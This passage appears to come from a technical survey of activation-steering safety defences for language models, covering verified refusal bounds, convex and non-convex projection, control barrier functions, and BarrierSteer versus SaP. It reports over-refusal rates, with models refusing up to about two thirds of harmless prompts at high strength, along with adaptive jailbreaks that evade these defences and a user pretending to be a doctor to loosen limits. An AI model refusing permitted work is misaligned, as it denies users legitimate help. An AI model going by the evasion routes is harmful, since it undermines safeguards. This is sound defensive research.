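Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, so a refusal that mentioned one would count too. The model drew each token from the ten most probable at temperature 1 (which neither sharpens nor flattens the probabilities), for at most 128 tokens. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, sampling found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 0.052 on the probability of one. The search gave a lower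 bound of about 4 in 10 million. The upper bound is more than 100,000 times the lower one, but we know from the lower bound that the probability isn't zero.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that a lower bound on harm can show that a model is unsafe for a prompt but never that it is safe. Their program computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability of an acceptable answer. It always extends the most probable unfinished answer and checks finished answers with a fixed test, such as a toxicity classifier. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.70, the unacceptable ones 0.05 and the unresolved ones 0.25, then the probability of an acceptable answer is between 0.70 and 0.95. Further exploration can only narrow this range, so the program can stop at any time.

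Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the probability of an acceptable answer is at least 0.9, and risky if it is lower. If the lower bound on this probability is below 0.9 and the upper bound is above it, the prompt is left unclassified. For each task, they tested 300 prompts that combined a request with adversarial instructions.

| Model | Toxicity: risky, safe, open | Insecure code: risky, safe, open |
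|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54, 142, 104 | 103, 54, 143 |
| Qwen3 30B | 93, 74, 133 | 97, 57, 146 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 262, 0, 38 | 120, 19, 161 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 281, 1, 18 | 117, 59, 124 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 279, 1, 20 | 155, 25, 120 |

The bounds hold for these prompts and weights at temperature 1, for answers of at most 32 tokens, under the chosen test. A "safe" prompt may still lead to an unacceptable answer one time in ten. Verifying a prompt took about two minutes. Longer answers have many more possible beginnings, so they take more computation to verify, and Wadhwa and colleagues leave them to future work.

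The results for individual prompts also extend to the whole collection they were drawn from. With 95% confidence, at least 14% of the toxicity prompts in that collection are risky for Qwen3 4B, at least 26% for Qwen3 30B, and at least 83% for each of the other three models. These percentages don't apply to new kinds of prompts that an attacker might write, because those prompts are outside the collection.

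Wadhwa and colleagues verified models without projections, but their method needs only the next-token probabilities, which a model with a projection also produces. A designer could therefore compute the bounds for a prompt with and without the projection. If the lower bound with the projection exceeded the upper bound without it, this would prove that the projection made an acceptable answer to that prompt more likely, without assuming anything about what the activations represent. The test for acceptable answers would also have to reject unreadable text.

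## Acceptable regions that are not convex

The projection theorem requires a convex safe set, and a designer can always choose one. But the acceptable region depends on the model and on what people want, and it may not be convex. A small example from the last layer of a language model shows why.

### Good answers with a bad midpoint

The last layer scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activation and that token's row of a matrix. Suppose a user asks for a friendly nickname, and the candidate tokens are "Champ", with row (1, 1), "Buddy", with row (−1, 1), and an insult, with row (0, 1.5).

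| Final activation | Score of "Champ" | Score of "Buddy" | Score of the insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | −1 | 1.5 |
| (−2, 1) | −1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

A program that always picks the highest score writes "Champ" from (2, 1) and "Buddy" from (−2, 1). From their midpoint, (0, 1), it writes the insult. The activations that give one token the highest score form a convex set, because each comparison with another token defines a half-space. But the acceptable region is the union of these sets for all the acceptable tokens, and a union of convex sets may not be convex.

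Limits that depend on context can also make the acceptable region non-convex. Let x₁ measure how much detail an answer gives about drug doses, and let x₂ measure how clearly the user is a doctor. Suppose the limit on x₁ is 3 when x₂ is below 5, and 9 otherwise. Then (3, 1) and (9, 5) are acceptable, but their midpoint (6, 3) is not. In general, a limit of the form x₁ ≤ b(x₂) gives a convex region only if b is concave, meaning that its graph never dips below the segment between any two of its points.

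For any fixed x₂, the permitted values of x₁ form a convex set, so a program that leaves x₂ unchanged can correct x₁ with the half-space formula. The program then relies on its estimate of the context, so a user who successfully pretends to be a doctor raises the limit from 3 to 9.

Harmful activations may also form a convex cluster with acceptable ones all around it. Let the harmful region be the open unit disc centred at the origin, and let C be the rest of the plane. The nearest point of C to (0.01, 0) is (1, 0), and the nearest point to (−0.01, 0) is (−1, 0), so projection increases the distance between these two activations from 0.02 to 2. At the origin, the projection is undefined because every point on the unit circle is equally near.

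Such a jump isn't always a problem; in the nickname example, either friendly answer is acceptable. But a rounding error can determine which one the model writes, and a program that corrects one token towards one answer and the next token towards the other may produce a mixture of both.

### The Bunt–Motzkin theorem

Every closed set that isn't convex produces these ties for some points. This follows from the Bunt–Motzkin theorem, which states that a closed set in Euclidean space is convex if it has exactly one nearest point to every x. Together with the Hilbert projection theorem, this means that projection always has a unique result exactly when the set is nonempty, closed and convex. Bunt proved the theorem in the early 1930s. According to *Kirszbraun's Intersection Property and Nonexpansive Extensions* (2026), Motzkin proved the two-dimensional case in 1935 and Kritikos independently proved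 the full theorem in 1938.

One proof turns ties into kinks in a function. For any point c of C,

‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2(x·c − ½‖c‖²),

so the nearest point to x is the c that maximises x·c − ½‖c‖². Let F(x) be this maximum. If x has a single nearest point, F is smooth at x and its gradient there is Px. If several points tie, F has a kink. For the outside of the unit disc, F(x) = ‖x‖ − ½ for every x in the disc. The graph of this function is a cone with its tip at the origin, where the tie occurs.

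Suppose that no x has a tie, so F has no kinks and is differentiable everywhere. F is the convex conjugate of the function f that equals ½‖c‖² on C and is infinite elsewhere. (The conjugate of f is the maximum over c of x·c − f(c).) *Applications of Convex Analysis within Mathematics* (Aragón Artacho, Borwein and colleagues, 2013) contains a theorem that a function satisfying a certain continuity condition is convex if its conjugate is differentiable. Here f satisfies that condition, so f is convex. The set where a convex function is finite is always convex, and for f that set is C, so C is convex.

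Changing the distance doesn't help much. A weighted distance that comes from an inner product becomes Euclidean after a linear change of coordinates, which preserves convexity, so the theorem still applies. Bauschke, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Bregman distances and Chebyshev sets*, proved a version for Bregman distances, a family that includes the KL divergence. They also note that the question was still open for infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, but activations have finitely many dimensions.

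### Uniqueness near the boundary

Ties are unavoidable, but they may occur only far from C. Federer defined the reach of a set as the largest distance R such that every point less than R from the set has a unique nearest point in it. The outside of the unit disc has reach 1, since the only tie is at the centre. *On geometric properties of sets of positive reach in E^d* explains that closed convex sets are the limiting case, with infinite reach. *A characterization of the local structure of two-dimensional sets with positive reach* (2025) includes bounded regions with sufficiently smooth boundaries among the sets with positive reach.

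This property is also called uniform prox-regularity. *Optimal Control of Prox-Regular Sweeping Processes with Variable Time* (2026) illustrates it with a ball of fixed radius that rolls along the outside of the set's boundary. In the example, the outside of C is the harmful disc, and a ball of radius 1 just fits inside it.

A weaker form of the angle inequality holds for sets with positive reach. For a convex set, (x − Px)·(y − Px) is at most zero for every y in C. For a set with reach R, and x nearer to C than R,

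(x − Px)·(y − Px) ≤ ‖x − Px‖ ‖y − Px‖² / (2R),

which follows from an inequality that *On the structure of sets with positive reach* (2016) lists among the known facts. The right side tends to zero as R grows, which gives back the convex case.

The proof that projection never increases distances used the angle inequality twice, once for each activation. The same steps with the weaker inequality give

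‖Px − Py‖ ≤ 2R/(2R − r − s) × ‖x − y‖,

where r and s are the distances of x and y from C. *Shortest curves in proximally smooth sets* (2023) proves this bound. If two activations lie 0.5 inside the harmful disc, the factor is 2. For (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0), which lie 0.99 inside, it is 100, exactly the growth from 0.02 to 2 found earlier.

A designer could therefore project activations that fall slightly outside the region and have the model refuse to answer when they fall far outside it. If the cut-off is at a distance of R/2, the projection at most doubles the distance between any two activations. Adversarial prompts would cause more refusals, which may be acceptable.

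This plan requires R to be positive, and a single corner can reduce it to zero. Suppose text is harmful only if it both describes a weapon (x₁ > 0) and presents the description as fact (x₂ > 0). The safe set C is then all points with x₁ ≤ 0 or x₂ ≤ 0. For any positive t, the point (t, t) has two nearest safe points, (t, 0) and (0, t), each at distance t. Ties therefore occur arbitrarily close to C, so R is zero. The dosage example has a corner of this kind at (3, 5), and the cones that Uehara and colleagues used as limits have one at the tip.

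*Constrained Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with One Projection* (2026) gives a lower bound on the reach when a single smooth constraint g(x) ≤ 0 defines C. If the gradient of g has length at least σ everywhere on the boundary and changes by at most L per unit of distance, the reach is at least σ/L. For the disc, g(x) = 1 − ‖x‖² has σ = 2 and L = 2, which gives the correct reach of 1. A learned classifier with σ = 0.5 and L = 10 would have a guaranteed reach of only 0.05. For a deep classifier, σ and L are hard to bound well, so the guarantee may cover only tiny corrections.

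### Replacing or reshaping the region

A designer can keep the full guarantee by projecting onto a convex set inside the acceptable region, such as the half-plane x₁ ≥ 1 when the acceptable region is the outside of the disc. Every corrected activation is then acceptable, but the projection also moves some activations that were already acceptable. For example, it moves (−5, 0) to (1, 0). No other convex set does much better, because any convex set that avoids the disc lies in a half-plane on one side of it. This may not matter for a robot that can always pass an obstacle on the right, but it matters for a chatbot that has to answer some users in French and others in English, if the activations for the two languages lie on opposite sides of a harmful region.

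The convex hull of the acceptable region can instead be too large. Projecting onto it never moves an acceptable activation, but it also leaves harmful activations unchanged when they lie between acceptable ones. For example, the hull of the outside of the disc is the whole plane, so projecting onto it imposes no limit. A hull is more useful when the gaps it fills are small, or when prompts rarely produce activations there.

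A union of convex pieces can follow the region more closely. The half-planes x₁ ≥ 1, x₁ ≤ −1, x₂ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≤ −1 cover everything outside a square with side 2. The square has area 4 and the disc about 3.14, so the union excludes few acceptable activations. To find the nearest point of the union, a program projects the activation onto each piece and keeps the nearest result.

The jumps remain, and the flat pieces add new ones. The point (0.9, 0.9) can go to (1, 0.9) or (0.9, 1), both only 0.1 away, and there are ties at even smaller distances closer to the square's corner. Replacing the smooth boundary with flat pieces therefore reduces the reach from 1 to 0. A program could avoid frequent switching by keeping the piece it used for the previous token unless another is much nearer, but its corrections would then depend on the earlier text and would not always be the shortest.

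A change of coordinates can remove the jumps for some regions. One example is the curved strip of points with x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between x₁² − 1 and x₁² + 1. It isn't convex, because (−1, 2) and (1, 2) belong to it but their midpoint, (0, 2), doesn't. Subtracting x₁² from the second coordinate turns the strip into a rectangle. A program can project onto the rectangle and then add x₁² back, using the corrected value of x₁.

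The Euclidean projection of (0, 3) is not unique, because (1.22, 2.5) and (−1.22, 2.5) are equally near, both about 1.32 away. The change of coordinates gives the single result (0, 1), at distance 2. Nearby points now have nearby results, but the correction is longer than necessary. The map can also increase the distance between points. It sends (2, 10) and (1.9, 10), which are 0.1 apart, to (2, 5) and (1.9, 4.61), which are about 0.4 apart.

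Homeomorphic projection, which Liang, Chen and Low proposed in 2023, learns the change of coordinates instead of using a formula. It trains an invertible neural network to map the permitted region to a ball through a homeomorphism, which is a continuous map with a continuous inverse. It then moves a violating point towards the ball's centre until the corresponding point in the original coordinates meets the limits.

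Such a map exists only if the region is shaped like a ball, in one piece and without holes. The two half-planes x₁ ≤ −1 and x₁ ≥ 1 fail this condition because a continuous map can't join separate pieces. The outside of the disc also fails, because a loop around the disc can't shrink to a point without crossing the harmful region, whereas every loop in a ball can.

### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions limit how a state moves instead of replacing it with its nearest permitted point. A barrier b(x) is non-negative on C and negative outside it. If a controller chooses the velocity u of the state x directly, the usual condition is

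∇b(x)·u ≥ −αb(x),

where ∇b is the gradient of b and α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which b changes. For b to be a control barrier function, some available u must satisfy the condition at every relevant state.

On the boundary b is zero, so the condition requires that b not fall, which is Nagumo's condition for forward invariance. Inside C the state may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly as it gets closer. For the limit x ≤ 3, take b(x) = 3 − x and α = 1. At x = 1 the state may rise at a rate of at most 2, and at x = 2.9 at a rate of at most 0.1. Along any path that meets the condition, b after time t is at least e^(−αt) times its starting value. If the state starts outside C, b is negative and has to rise, so the state moves back towards C.

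Even if the barrier is curved and C is not convex, the permitted velocities at a fixed x always form a half-space. The controller can therefore use the half-space formula to find the permitted velocity closest to the proposed velocity. This projects the velocity, rather than the state, onto a convex set.

The condition doesn't remove the difficulty at the centre of the harmful disc. With b(x) = ‖x‖² − 1, the gradient at the origin is zero, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ α, which no velocity satisfies. At (0.01, 0) the velocity must be at least about 50α to the right, and at (−0.01, 0) it must be at least about 50α to the left, so small differences near the centre still lead to opposite corrections.

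*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) applies barriers to activations as they pass through a transformer's layers. It treats depth as continuous time and requires the toxicity score of the last position's activation to stay below a threshold. The controller changes only the first token's activation, which affects the last position indirectly, through attention, much as braking affects a car's position by changing its speed. The paper therefore uses a second-order barrier, which also takes into account how fast the score is changing.

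Silvestre and colleagues prove that, for almost every choice of attention weights, controlling that one token is enough, provided the score can always change in some direction. The proof applies to the continuous-time model, which only approximates a network with a finite number of layers. They leave the design of a controller to later work.

### How BarrierSteer corrects an activation

BarrierSteer treats each token, rather than each layer, as a time step. Tran and colleagues train several barriers (four by default), each a five-layer neural network that maps an activation from layer 20 to one number. As in SaP, training aims to set the limits so that each safe activation satisfies all of them and each unsafe one breaks at least one, but BarrierSteer's boundaries can be curved.

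If the activation h of the current token breaks a limit, the program compares it with the previous token's activation h₀. It looks for the change u that is closest to h − h₀ and satisfies

∇b(h)·u ≥ −αb(h),

then replaces h with h₀ + u. This amounts to projecting h onto a half-space, but the half-space depends on the previous activation as well as the barrier. A flat limit on a single number is enough to show the consequences. Suppose the limit is x ≤ 3, so b(x) = 3 − x, with α = 0.1 and a current activation of 5. Then b = −2, and the condition permits only changes of −0.2 or lower.

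| Previous activation | Original change | Permitted change closest to it | BarrierSteer's result | Projection onto x ≤ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 4 | +1 | −0.2 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 9 | −4 | −4 | 5 | 3 |

When the previous activation was 2, the correction is larger than necessary. When it was 4, the result still breaks the limit. When it was 9, the activation was already moving in the right direction, so the program makes no correction.

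To combine several barriers b₁ to b_K, Tran and colleagues merge them into one smooth function,

B(h) = −(1/κ) log(e^(−κb₁(h)) + … + e^(−κb_K(h))).

B is never higher than the lowest barrier, so all the limits hold whenever B is at least zero. With κ = 1 and barrier values of 1 and 2, for example, B is about 0.69. Because B is smooth, it can be up to (log K)/κ below the lowest barrier, so the merged limit excludes some activations that every separate limit permits. For four barriers and κ = 100, the gap is at most 0.014. Merging leaves only one barrier, so the half-space formula is enough to solve the program.

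Tran and colleagues prove that the merged safe set is locally forward invariant, and that outside it each step multiplies the violation by at most e^(−α). This guarantees a reduction of about 9.5% per step when α = 0.1, and about 1% when α = 0.01. So even if the theorem's assumptions hold, it guarantees much less than a projection, which removes the whole violation at once.

The theorem assumes that the barriers have continuous gradients, which is true by design. It also assumes that the difference between two successive activations describes the local motion well. The proof treats the activation as moving continuously from the point where the program computed the barrier and its gradient. In practice, the program evaluates both at h but takes a whole step from h₀. In the last row of the table, this mismatch leaves the violation at 2, although the theorem predicts at most 1.81. Experiments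 would be needed to find out how often real activations violate the second assumption.

### BarrierSteer against SaP

Tran and colleagues put BarrierSteer through the same tests as SaP, using unfamiliar harmful behaviours. ASR is averaged over nine attack methods, all of which also supplied training examples. They also used an adaptive attack, which played no part in training and searches for prompts that work while the defence is active. Over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless prompts that the model refuses. Each cell gives the percentages without a defence, with SaP and with BarrierSteer.

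| Model | ASR | ASR, adaptive attack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5, 8.0, 0.0 | 70.0, 67.3, 53.0 | 28.0, 33.3, 32.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2, 23.9, 0.8 | 74.0, 70.0, 19.6 | 20.4, 15.6, 21.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1, 6.9, 1.3 | 72.0, 76.0, 1.6 | 41.6, 38.7, 43.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9, 5.4, 0.7 | 62.0, 63.3, 24.8 | 27.6, 29.5, 29.4 |

BarrierSteer does better than SaP against both kinds of attack on every model. The adaptive results are more informative, because a real attacker can keep trying new prompts. SaP hardly helps against adaptive attacks. BarrierSteer helps a great deal on three models, but on Gemma more than half of the adaptive attacks still succeed, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs.

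With BarrierSteer, accuracy on MMLU changed by at most 0.1 percentage points on three models and fell from 64.7% to 63.1% on Ministral. Changes on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, were also small except on Qwen, where accuracy fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. On Qwen, SaP gave 12.6%, and two methods with fixed directions gave similar figures. BarrierSteer gave the same result at a tenth of its strength, so the drop may come from something common to the steering runs rather than from the size of the corrections.

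The strength α has a large effect. These are the results for Ministral:

| α | ASR | ASR, adaptive attack | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.6% | 61.3% | 15.5% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 19.6% | 21.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 11.3% | 68.3% | 55.8% | 10.3% |

When α is 0.01, most adaptive attacks succeed, and when it is 0.2, the model refuses two thirds of harmless prompts and fails at mathematics. The useful range is narrow and differs between models. On Qwen, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 already doubled over-refusal, from 29.4% to 60.1%.

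Tran and colleagues state that their main comparison uses α = 0.01, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match their results elsewhere for α = 0.1. Only Qwen's match 0.01. On Gemma, adaptive attacks succeeded 73% of the time with α = 0.01, slightly more than the 70% without any defence. If they chose α for each model after seeing these test results, the defence will probably do somewhat worse on new prompts.

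BarrierSteer is also much faster than SaP. A correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token on Qwen, compared with 191 for SaP. Generating a complete set of answers took 35.3 seconds without a defence, 39.4 with BarrierSteer and 102.1 with SaP. The speedup comes mainly from replacing gradient descent with a formula, not from the curved boundaries, since the same formula works with flat ones.

Detecting unsafe activations explains only part of BarrierSteer's benefit. On Gemma, Tran and colleagues used the trained barriers only to decide when to intervene, and then applied a fixed correction. The attack success rate was 18.2% when they added a fixed vector and 12.5% when they removed a fixed direction, compared with zero for BarrierSteer's own correction.

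### Curved limits against flat ones

SaP and BarrierSteer differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about the effect of the safe set's shape. Tran and colleagues isolated this effect better in a separate experiment. They trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm on Qwen, first as a five-layer network and then as a linear probe. With linear probes, the safe set is an ordinary polytope. They tested both versions on 1,120 new prompts. The undefended model gave harmful answers to 22.77% of them.

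| How the program combines the limits | Harmful answers, curved limits | Harmful answers, flat limits |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the two most violated limits | 10.60% | 12.44% |
| Solves for all limits together | 1.82% | 8.87% |
| Merges them into one barrier B | 0.86% | 2.89% |

Curved limits did better than flat ones in every row, but with merging, flat limits still removed about 87% of the harmful answers, compared with 96% for curved ones. The way the limits were combined mattered more than their shape. With flat limits, changing how they were combined reduced harmful answers from 12.44% to 2.89%.

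The figures for merging need caution, because this experiment used α = 1 and κ = 0.01. With 14 barriers, the gap (log K)/κ is about 264. If all the barriers have the same value, that value must exceed this gap before B becomes positive, and nothing in the training loss pushes values that high. Once any single limit triggers a correction, the program may treat the activation as an enormous violation and push it very far. Tran and colleagues don't report over-refusal for this experiment. In their other tests on Qwen, α = 1 led to 77% over-refusal, and MMLU accuracy fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. Some of the drop from 22.77% to 0.86% may come from answers that are no longer useful.

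The advantage of curved limits does not prove that the acceptable region isn't convex, since a ball has a curved boundary and is convex. Tran and colleagues did not test whether the regions their networks learned were convex. A five-layer network also has far more parameters than a linear probe, so it could fit even a convex region better.

### Evidence about the shape of real regions

Linear probes often separate safe from unsafe inputs well. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, tested this on eight small models. For each domain, such as finance or law, they used 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts to find the direction that best separates the two groups at each layer. They then used another 100 prompts to select the layer with the best separation, and trained a linear probe there.

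They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of unsafe prompts found, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Scores were generally above 0.90 in finance, regulation and law, but fell to around 0.75 for some models on social media. On a dataset of implicit hate speech, even the strongest models reached only the low to mid 0.70s. A single flat boundary therefore works well for some kinds of harm but rather poorly for toxicity, which LiSeCo limits with such a boundary.

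The "single direction" in the paper's title is also one direction per domain. If a program enforces all the domains' limits at once, the safe set is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. But if the finance limit applies only to questions about finance, the limits depend on context, and the combined region may not be convex, as in the doctor example.

Even perfect separation of the examples would not show that the acceptable region is convex. Suppose the harmful region is again the unit disc, and the harmful examples come from inside it while the acceptable ones come only from its right, such as (2, 0) and (3, 1). The half-plane x₁ ≥ 1 classifies every example correctly. But the acceptable region surrounds the disc, so projecting onto the half-plane would move every acceptable activation with x₁ < 1.

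Examples can show that the acceptable region is not convex. If an unsafe activation is a weighted average of safe ones, any convex set that contains the safe activations must contain the unsafe one too. A linear program can search for such cases. The result holds only if the labels are right, which is doubtful when every activation in a response gets the label of the whole response.

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), Tětková and colleagues took pairs of activations from the same class and checked how many points on the segment between them also belonged to that class. They found that these class regions were approximately convex in networks for images, sound, text and other data, and that training a network further on a specific task generally made them more convex.

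This makes convex limits more plausible, but the classes were categories that a network had learned to tell apart. When a linear last layer picks the class with the highest score, each class's region in that layer is automatically convex, as it was for each token in the nickname example. "Acceptable" is broader than "cat" or "Champ" because it covers many different answers, and a union of convex regions may not be convex.

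*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) reports cones of directions in activation space that control whether a model refuses a request. Each cone contains all the combinations of a few basic directions with non-negative weights, so it is convex. The finding suggests that a single half-space is too simple a description of refusal. But a cone of directions that change refusal is different from the region of activations in which the model refuses. That region also differs from the acceptable region, because refusing a harmless question is not acceptable behaviour.

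A more direct test would start with two activations at the same position in the same prompt that both lead to acceptable answers. A researcher could run the remaining layers from their midpoint and have people judge the resulting text. If the midpoint reliably produced a harmful answer, the acceptable region for that prompt would not be convex. Acceptable answers from many midpoints would make convexity more plausible without proving it, and only for activations similar to those tested.

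## What thousands of dimensions change

Even if the acceptable region is convex, finding it can become much harder as the number of coordinates, d, grows, because the number of facets or examples needed to describe a set can grow exponentially with d. Once the region is known, doubling d only about doubles the work of projecting onto it, provided it is defined by a few half-spaces.

### A ball in a box

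In d dimensions, the cube in which every coordinate lies between −1 and 1 has volume 2^d. The ball of radius 1 inside it has volume π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ(d/2 + 1) is the factorial of d/2, extended to fractions. *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (Keith Ball, 1997) derives the formula for the ball.

| Dimensions | Share of the cube that the ball fills | Distance from the centre to a corner |
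|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 3.2 |
| 100 | about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 10 |

The rest of the volume is in the corners. Limiting each coordinate separately to the range found in safe examples creates such a box. If only the ball were acceptable, almost every point in the 100-dimensional box would be unacceptable, even though each of its coordinates would be in the acceptable range. With 4,096 coordinates, a random point in the cube is typically about 37 units from the centre.

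### Flat limits around a round region

A designer can cut off the corners with more half-spaces, but a close fit takes an enormous number of them. Suppose a polytope contains the ball of radius 1 and lies inside the ball of radius R. Each half-space has the form v·x ≤ 1, where v has length at most 1, since a longer v would exclude part of the inner ball.

Points farther than R along any unit direction θ are outside the polytope, so some limit must exclude them, which requires v·θ ≥ 1/R. The directions that a single limit covers in this way form a cap that makes up at most a fraction e^(−d/(2R²)) of the sphere. The caps together must cover the whole sphere, so the polytope needs at least e^(d/(2R²)) facets.

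For R = 2, the minimum is about 270,000 facets in 100 dimensions and 10²²² in 4,096. A looser fit requires fewer facets. With R = 10, the minimum in 4,096 dimensions is about 780 million, but the polytope may then extend ten times as far as the acceptable region in some directions.

The problem remains when the mismatch is measured by volume. *Approximating the Euclidean Ball by Polytopes* (Gorodzha, Hoehner and Kur, 2026) gives a lower bound on the number of facets needed for a given error, where the error includes both the volume wrongly included and the volume wrongly left out. For an error of 10% in 4,096 dimensions, the bound exceeds 10⁹⁸⁴. Kur (2017) proved in *Approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes* that with N facets, where N is at least 10^d, the error can be as small as a constant times N^(−2/(d−1)). At that rate, halving the error takes twice as many facets in three dimensions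 and about 2²⁰⁴⁷ times as many in 4,096 dimensions.

A ball is hard to describe with flat facets because it curves in every direction. If the acceptable region is a half-space, one facet describes it exactly in any number of dimensions.

### Why new safe examples fall outside the hull

Lindner and colleagues guaranteed safety by staying within the convex hull of safe examples. In high-dimensional spaces, the hull becomes too strict an estimate of what is safe, because it hardly ever contains a new safe example.

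When there are fewer examples than coordinates, the examples' convex hull has no volume, just as three points in space span only a flat triangle. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that a new point will then almost never lie in the hull.

Collecting more examples helps surprisingly little. Suppose N examples x₁ to x_N lie in the ball of radius 1 around the origin, and y is a point of their hull. Then y is a weighted average of the examples, so y·y is the same weighted average of the numbers y·xᵢ. At least one example must therefore have y·xᵢ ≥ y·y. Rearranged, this condition reads

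‖y − xᵢ/2‖ ≤ ‖xᵢ‖/2,

so y lies in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to xᵢ. That ball has a radius of at most ½ and fills at most a share 2^(−d) of the unit ball. N of these small balls cover the whole hull, so the hull fills at most N/2^d of the unit ball. With a billion examples in 100 dimensions, a new example drawn at random from the ball has less than one chance in 10²¹ of landing in the hull.

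In *Approximation of the Sphere by Polytopes Having Few Vertices*, Barany and Furedi (1988) studied how well a polytope approximates the d-dimensional ball when its number of vertices grows slowly with d, for example polynomially. Gorodzha and colleagues found that, to approximate the ball to a fixed error in volume, the logarithm of the number of vertices has to grow like d log d if all the vertices lie in the ball, but only like √d if they may lie outside it. Safe examples are by definition inside the acceptable region, so a designer who uses them as vertices needs the larger number of vertices.

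Real data don't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested images from three standard collections. They used a trained network to turn each image into 512 numbers, picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random, and counted how many test images lay in the convex hull of the training images.

| Collection | Training images | In the hull, 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
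|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000,000 | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A hull may therefore work well for a designer who knows ten relevant features, as in the driving example, but not for one who uses whole activations.

Even when data has a simple structure, new points can fall outside the convex hull of the examples. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, yet no point on it lies in the hull of other points on the circle. Balestriero and colleagues found that the chance of a new point falling inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. The rescaled activations inside a transformer all have roughly the same length, so they lie close to a sphere. If their lengths were exactly equal, the hull of the examples would never contain a new activation.

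A program that projects onto the hull would therefore change nearly every safe activation, possibly by a lot. As an extreme case, suppose 1,000 examples of length 1 are all perpendicular to each other, and a new activation of length 1 is perpendicular to all of them. Its squared distance from a weighted average of the examples is 1 plus the sum of the squared weights. This is smallest when the weights are equal, so the activation projects to the plain average of the examples. Every activation perpendicular to the examples projects to that same point, which erases the differences between those activations. Real activations aren't all perpendicular to each other, so projection would erase less.

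One remedy is to enlarge the hull. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), a paper on optimisation with learned constraints, says that the hull may be too conservative in high dimensions and describes an enlarged version. Adding every point within a fixed distance of the hull, for example, keeps the set closed and convex. But the added points aren't averages of safe examples, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

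Chen and colleagues abandoned the hull for a different reason, the amount of computation it requires. The QuickHull algorithm, which Lindner and colleagues used, can take on the order of N^(d/2) steps for N examples when d is even. With 1,000 examples in 20 dimensions, that is 10³⁰ steps. Chen and colleagues instead used the Convex Polytope Machine, which trains a classifier with a chosen number of facets by gradient descent.

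The cost of QuickHull comes from finding the hull's facets, and a projection doesn't need them. A program can look directly for the weights tᵢ ≥ 0, summing to 1, that minimise

‖t₁x₁ + … + t_Nx_N − x‖².

Projecting an activation onto the convex hull of N safe examples is a quadratic program with N unknowns, which is practical to solve for thousands of examples. The more serious obstacle is that the hull fails to contain new safe examples.

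### What learning theory offers

The number of examples needed to approximate an unknown convex set can grow exponentially with the square root of the dimension. In *Learning convex bodies is hard*, Goyal and Rademacher (2009) proved that a learner given random points spread evenly over a convex body in d dimensions can need 2^(c√(d/ε)) points to find the body to within a small error ε, where c is a positive constant. This holds even if the learner can also check whether any chosen point belongs to the body.

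To prove this, Goyal and Rademacher construct bodies that are hard to tell apart. They start from the n-dimensional version of an octahedron, which has 2^n facets. They can add a low pyramid to any combination of facets, and the body stays convex. The learner can detect a pyramid only if a random point lands in it, so with far fewer than 2^n points it can't know about most of them. All the pyramids together have only 1/(n − 1) of the octahedron's volume, so missing them causes only a small error. Goyal and Rademacher therefore combine many such bodies, each with on the order of √d coordinates, until the small errors add up to a large one.

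The result concerns the worst case, and some convex sets are much easier to learn. One example is the simplex, the d-dimensional version of a triangle, which has d + 1 facets. According to *Efficient learning of simplices* (2012), the number of random points needed to learn a simplex grows at most polynomially with d.

A gap between the safe and unsafe examples can remove the dimension from the bound on how many examples are needed. Gottlieb, Kaufman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning convex polytopes with margin*, assume that all examples lie in the unit ball and that some polytope with t facets separates the two classes, with no example within a margin γ of the boundary, measured facet by facet. For an error of at most ε, they need a number of examples proportional to t/(εγ²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

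The margin helps because it limits how many ways a flat boundary can label the examples. Without a margin, a half-space in d dimensions can label some set of d + 1 points in every possible way. With a margin γ, it can do so for at most (2/γ + 1)² points. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, the limit is 4,097 points without a margin and 441 with γ = 0.1. If γ is below about 0.03, d + 1 is the smaller limit.

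For two facets, γ = 0.1 and a 5% error, the combined formulas give a requirement on the order of a million examples. Uehara and colleagues trained their combined model on 268,370, so the theoretical requirement is not too far from practice.

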